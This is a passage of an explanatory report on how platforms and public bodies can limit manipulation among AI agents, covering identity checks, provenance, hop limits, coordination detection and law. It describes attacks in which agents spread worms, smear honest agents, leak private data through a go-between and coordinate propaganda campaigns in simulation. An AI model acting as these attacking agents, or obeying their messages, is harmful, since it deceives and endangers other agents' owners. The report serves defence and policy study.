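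Comparing an agent's answers with and without the forum posts requires extra model calls, and it cannot distinguish manipulation from good evidence, since a genuine security warning would also change the answer. The answer without the posts may be unreliable too. The false claim could already be in the agent's memory or the model's training data, and that data may contain nothing about a software version released after training. Still, an owner could learn from the comparison that a recommendation depends on three forum posts, and check them before installing anything.

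## What can platforms and public bodies do to limit the spread?

Platform operators can tie accounts to accountable owners, record where text came from, slow down items that spread fast and look for accounts that act together. An agent cannot do these things for itself, because it sees only the posts and messages that reach it. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from simulations, and several of the measures are still proposals. Public bodies have mainly offered voluntary guidance. The closest binding law, the EU's AI Act, protects people but not AI agents from manipulation.

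### Tying accounts to owners

A fake-account attack works because readers count accounts, and one attacker can open many. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest giving each person only one basic credential. Every agent would carry a link to its owner's credential that other agents and the platform could check. One owner could still run twelve agents, but if all twelve recommended the same version of a software library, the platform could see that they shared an owner and count their recommendations as one.

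Without such a link, faking a good reputation can cost almost nothing. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a system for registering agents and their ratings on public blockchains. A single feedback record was enough to fabricate a reputation, for $0.0027 to $0.055 depending on the blockchain. The study found widespread manipulation through fake identities on all three blockchains it covered.

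Identity checks help only with the agents they cover. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody may have the standing to issue identities to every agent on the open internet. A company can identify the agents on its own service, but no company does this for an OpenClaw agent running on its owner's computer. Moltbook lets owners verify their agents, but they had verified only about 7% by June. Identification has gone further in payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase.

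Checks on owners also reduce privacy and openness. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks put privacy at risk, and that dissidents and whistleblowers need anonymity to speak safely. They suggest letting people post anonymously once verified. For example, a separate service could confirm that a real person owns an account without telling the platform who that person is.

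Another suggestion is that platforms charge a symbolic fee for each account. At $1 per account, the 17,000 people to whom Wiz traced 1.5 million Moltbook accounts would have paid an average of about $88 each, while an owner with one agent would have paid $1.

Attackers can hijack verified accounts or manipulate other people's agents, so verifying an agent's owner does not guarantee that its posts are honest. In Microsoft's smear test, the agent that posted the false claim had a real principal and would have passed an identity check.

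#### Ratings that cost money to fake

A marketplace operator can make fake accounts expensive without identifying their owners. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) bases sellers' ratings on 66 million payments by agents, totaling $6.1 million. A seller's rating depends on the chains of payments that connect it to the network a buyer already trusts.

One of the three methods uses maximum flow, which calculates how much can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity. Suppose an attacker creates 1,000 fake buyers who each pay $100 to the attacker's shop. A ranking by sales would credit the shop with $100,000. But if the fake buyers have spent only $5 with sellers in a real buyer's trusted network, at most $5 of flow can reach the shop through them. To raise the shop's rating, the attacker has to spend real money outside its own group.

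In simulated attacks involving 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method based on similarities between buyers. However, the average payment in the data was only about nine cents, so 20% of a typical buyer's spending may still be a small sum. The tested method also needs a record of payments, which most forums don't have.

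### Recording where text came from

An agent that finds the same claim in four posts cannot easily tell whether the claim has four sources or one. A provenance label could show which is true. Suppose account A claims that version 2.1 of a library is the safest. B repeats the claim after reading A's post, C after reading B's, and D after reading C's. The label on D's post would name A as the origin and B, C and D as relays, so a reader would know that A is the only source for all four posts.

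To produce such labels, the platform has to link each post to the earlier one it draws on. This is easy for reposts and quotations, but agents often reword what they read. The platform's records show which posts an agent fetched before it wrote, but not which one it used. The agent could declare its source, but a dishonest agent would leave it out, so a post without a listed source may not be original.

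Microsoft Research recommends that operators keep clear records of who sent what to whom in messages between agents. In its test with a go-between, a platform-wide record would have shown that the attacker's message reached the go-between before the questions began. It would also have given the operator a log of private conversations, which in this test included someone's medical schedule. Microsoft Research did not test these records, so it is unclear how much a provenance label would change what agents do.

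Provenance matters for tools as well as posts. Reid and colleagues cite AISI research on tools that agents can connect to through a common protocol, which found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. They recommend that publishers sign their tools cryptographically, so an agent can check where a tool came from before using it, and that registries withdraw compromised tools. A signature identifies the publisher but does not show that the tool is safe.

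### Slowing what spreads fast

Action limits on Microsoft's platform stopped the relay message too late to protect private data. Microsoft Research now proposes limiting how many times agents can pass on a message and quarantining suspected outbreaks.

A platform with a three-hop limit would refuse to deliver a message that agents had already passed on three times. If every infected agent infects two others, an outbreak that starts with one agent would then reach 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 more. Without a limit, it would reach 2,046 more after ten hops. But if agents reword a worm, the platform may treat it as a new message and restart the count. The limit would also block legitimate requests that need more than three hops.

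A platform can quarantine an item, holding it and its copies back until someone has checked them. Speed is a useful trigger in extreme cases, such as when one account published 4,999 Moltbook posts in a minute. It is less reliable at lower speeds, because a genuine warning about malicious software can also spread fast. An attacker could also get a warning quarantined by having fake accounts copy it.

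Limits on individual accounts depend on identity checks. A 30-minute delay between posts allows one account 48 posts a day, but an attacker with 100 accounts can publish 4,800.

#### When attackers capture the reputation system

On Microsoft's platform, access to some tools depended on other agents' votes, so an attacker who influenced the voters could influence which agents lost access. In the smear test, voters in the reputation system marked down an honest agent that objected. Microsoft Research does not say whether the agent lost any tools.

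*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends accepting feedback only when it relates to a verifiable interaction, and limiting how much any one record can change a score. It also recommends making influence more expensive when more money is at stake. The first measure is hard to apply on a forum, because agents vote on posts by strangers and there is often no earlier interaction to verify.

Reputation can also become entrenched without an attack. Reid and colleagues explain that agents with high standing attract more interactions and therefore more ratings, regardless of their quality. An operator could cap or reset scores, though a reset would erase honest agents' records too.

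### Finding accounts that act together

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulates an influence campaign on a network modelled on X. Ten operator agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag among 40 ordinary agents, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. All the agents used Llama 3.3 70B, and each simulation lasted 50 rounds.

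The researchers compared three versions of the campaign. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also held a discussion every five rounds, after which a separate agent combined their suggestions into a shared strategy.

| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Shared strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
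| Share of operators' reshares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Overlap in what agents reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of agents' own posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Reshares by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

The overlap score compares the posts that two agents reshared. If each reshared ten posts and four were the same, the score would be 0.4 with all posts weighted equally. The actual score gives less weight to posts that many agents reshared, because sharing a popular post is weak evidence that two agents are linked.

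Operators that knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as much as operators that planned together. Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents can coordinate without explicit guidelines. However, according to their appendix, the prompt for this version also included explicit coordination instructions, so knowing their teammates may not by itself explain the effect. They ran each version only three times. The university's own account, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), reports that the team later expanded the simulation to 500 agents and found consistent results.

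#### Behaviour or content?

The researchers advise platforms to focus less on the content of individual posts and more on how accounts behave together. Older bots repeated prepared text, which a platform could search for. A language model can word every post differently, so each one may pass for an ordinary opinion. But the accounts still have to support one another for the campaign to work, and this leaves a pattern. Comparing text across accounts also remains useful, since the operators' posts were much more alike than those of ordinary agents.

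Attackers can try to hide these patterns. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that language models make it easy to avoid surface signals, such as many accounts pushing the same content at once. Schroeder and colleagues expect malicious agents to vary when they post and to imitate genuine movements.

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, argue that analysing text works better against sophisticated bots than analysing account data and networks. On single posts from real accounts, their best detector scored a bot's post above a person's about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they averaged the scores of all an account's posts, the best figure rose to 99%. But the bots in this test had revealed themselves and predated current models, so newer ones would probably be harder to detect.

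The operator of a platform for AI agents needs to know which accounts secretly work together, and comparing how accounts behave is more useful for this than detecting AI-written text. Detection is little help because nearly all the text on such a platform is supposed to come from AI.

#### False positives

*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that coordinated patterns do not always come from manipulation. It cites research in which language-model agents spontaneously developed shared conventions. Agents on a forum may also behave alike because they run on the same model, follow the same skill file and wake at the same interval.

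In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues looked for accounts that were active in the same ten-minute windows, but unrelated agents can match by coincidence. Two agents that each post every 30 minutes have a one-in-three chance of always sharing a window. A platform with 15,000 active agents has about 112 million pairs, so if one unrelated pair in a million looked coordinated, the platform would wrongly flag about 112 pairs.

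Coordination does not prove influence either. The identical posts from the largest group in that study had an average score of only 1.3.

Trokhymovych and colleagues warn against using their detector for automatic bans and recommend that a person review any penalty. A platform could also count a suspected group's votes as one, which would do less harm than a ban if the suspicion was wrong.

#### Why platforms may hold back

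Luca Luceri, one of the Southern California researchers, told Ballon that aggressive detection could reduce a platform's number of active users. Schroeder and colleagues add that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and that users often don't leave in protest because they cannot recognise the fakes. Platforms would have a reason to act if manipulation drove many users away. But the researchers expect them to aim for a level of manipulation that keeps engagement high, not to eliminate it.

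### Warnings from other agents

Agents themselves can help slow an attack. Agents on Moltbook sometimes posted comments objecting to attacks. After one agent on Microsoft's platform published a privacy manifesto, new agents adopted better habits before they encountered an attack. Such warnings cost the operator almost nothing and can spread as quickly as the attack.

Attackers can also use false warnings. The smear on Microsoft's platform took the form of a warning about a suspicious agent, so a rule that automatically promoted warnings would have helped it spread. Schroeder and colleagues describe a similar weakness in systems that rely on user feedback, where malicious agents could approve their own propaganda and report honest opponents.

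A platform could treat general advice differently from accusations. Advice not to share private messages with supposed auditors does little harm even if no attack is under way. An accusation can ruin the reputation of the agent it names, so the operator could check its own logs before letting the post spread. In the smear test, the logs could have shown whether the target had been probing for access permissions. However, an attacker could submit more accusations than the platform's staff could check.

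### Proposals against AI swarms

Schroeder and 21 colleagues, writing in *Science*, propose a wider set of measures against malicious AI swarms. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities, coordinate towards shared goals and adapt to responses, with little human oversight.

They are mainly concerned about human audiences, especially fabricated consensus in politics. They present the harms as conditional, and note that a Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. When they discuss AI readers, they focus mostly on swarms that flood the web to contaminate training data. The table shows how their main proposals might work when the readers are agents.

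| Proposal | Use when agents are the readers |
|---|---|
| Constant monitoring for coordinated accounts, with public audits | Useful, but ordinary agents already behave alike |
| "AI shields" that label or hide suspected swarm posts | Easy to adapt, since software can remove a post before the model reads it |
| Proof that an account belongs to a human | Would have to become proof of an accountable owner |
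| Clearly labelled counter-messages from defensive agents | Risky, since attackers could imitate official messages |
| An international observatory that publishes verified incidents | Useful for attacks that move between platforms |
| No revenue for content that swarms spread | Limited, since attackers may want agents' data or their owners' money |

The researchers call counter-messages perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, because a government could use them to suppress dissent. They would allow counter-messages only with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation.

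Voluntary measures may not be enough, so one proposal is for advertising markets and app stores to exclude platforms that do not comply. However, governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

### What standards and law require

In the United States, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* produces voluntary guidelines and supports industry-led standards, so it does not bind platforms. NIST says one aim is to keep a lack of trust and compatibility from slowing the adoption of agents.

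The draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to link agents to specific users, log what the agents do and track where their prompts and data come from. The project would apply existing standards such as OAuth, which manages software permissions. But it focuses on agents inside businesses and other organisations and, at least initially, leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones an open platform has to deal with. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

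*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is not binding either, and states that it is not a policy document. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Its priorities include research on identifying agents and on monitoring groups of them to detect and stop coordinated misuse. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including traceable identity and stability when many agents interact. It acknowledges that research on practices for multi-agent systems is ongoing.

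The EU AI Act, which is binding, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could apply if an attacker's system manipulated an agent into giving its owner harmful advice. It probably would not cover an attack that only made agents upvote a post or follow an account. Laws against hacking could still apply if an attack stole data.

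The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. On an agent forum, such a mark would add little, because it does not show who controls an account or how many agents have relayed a claim. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties could cover a model's tendency to manipulate other agents, but they apply to the developer, not the platform where the agents meet.
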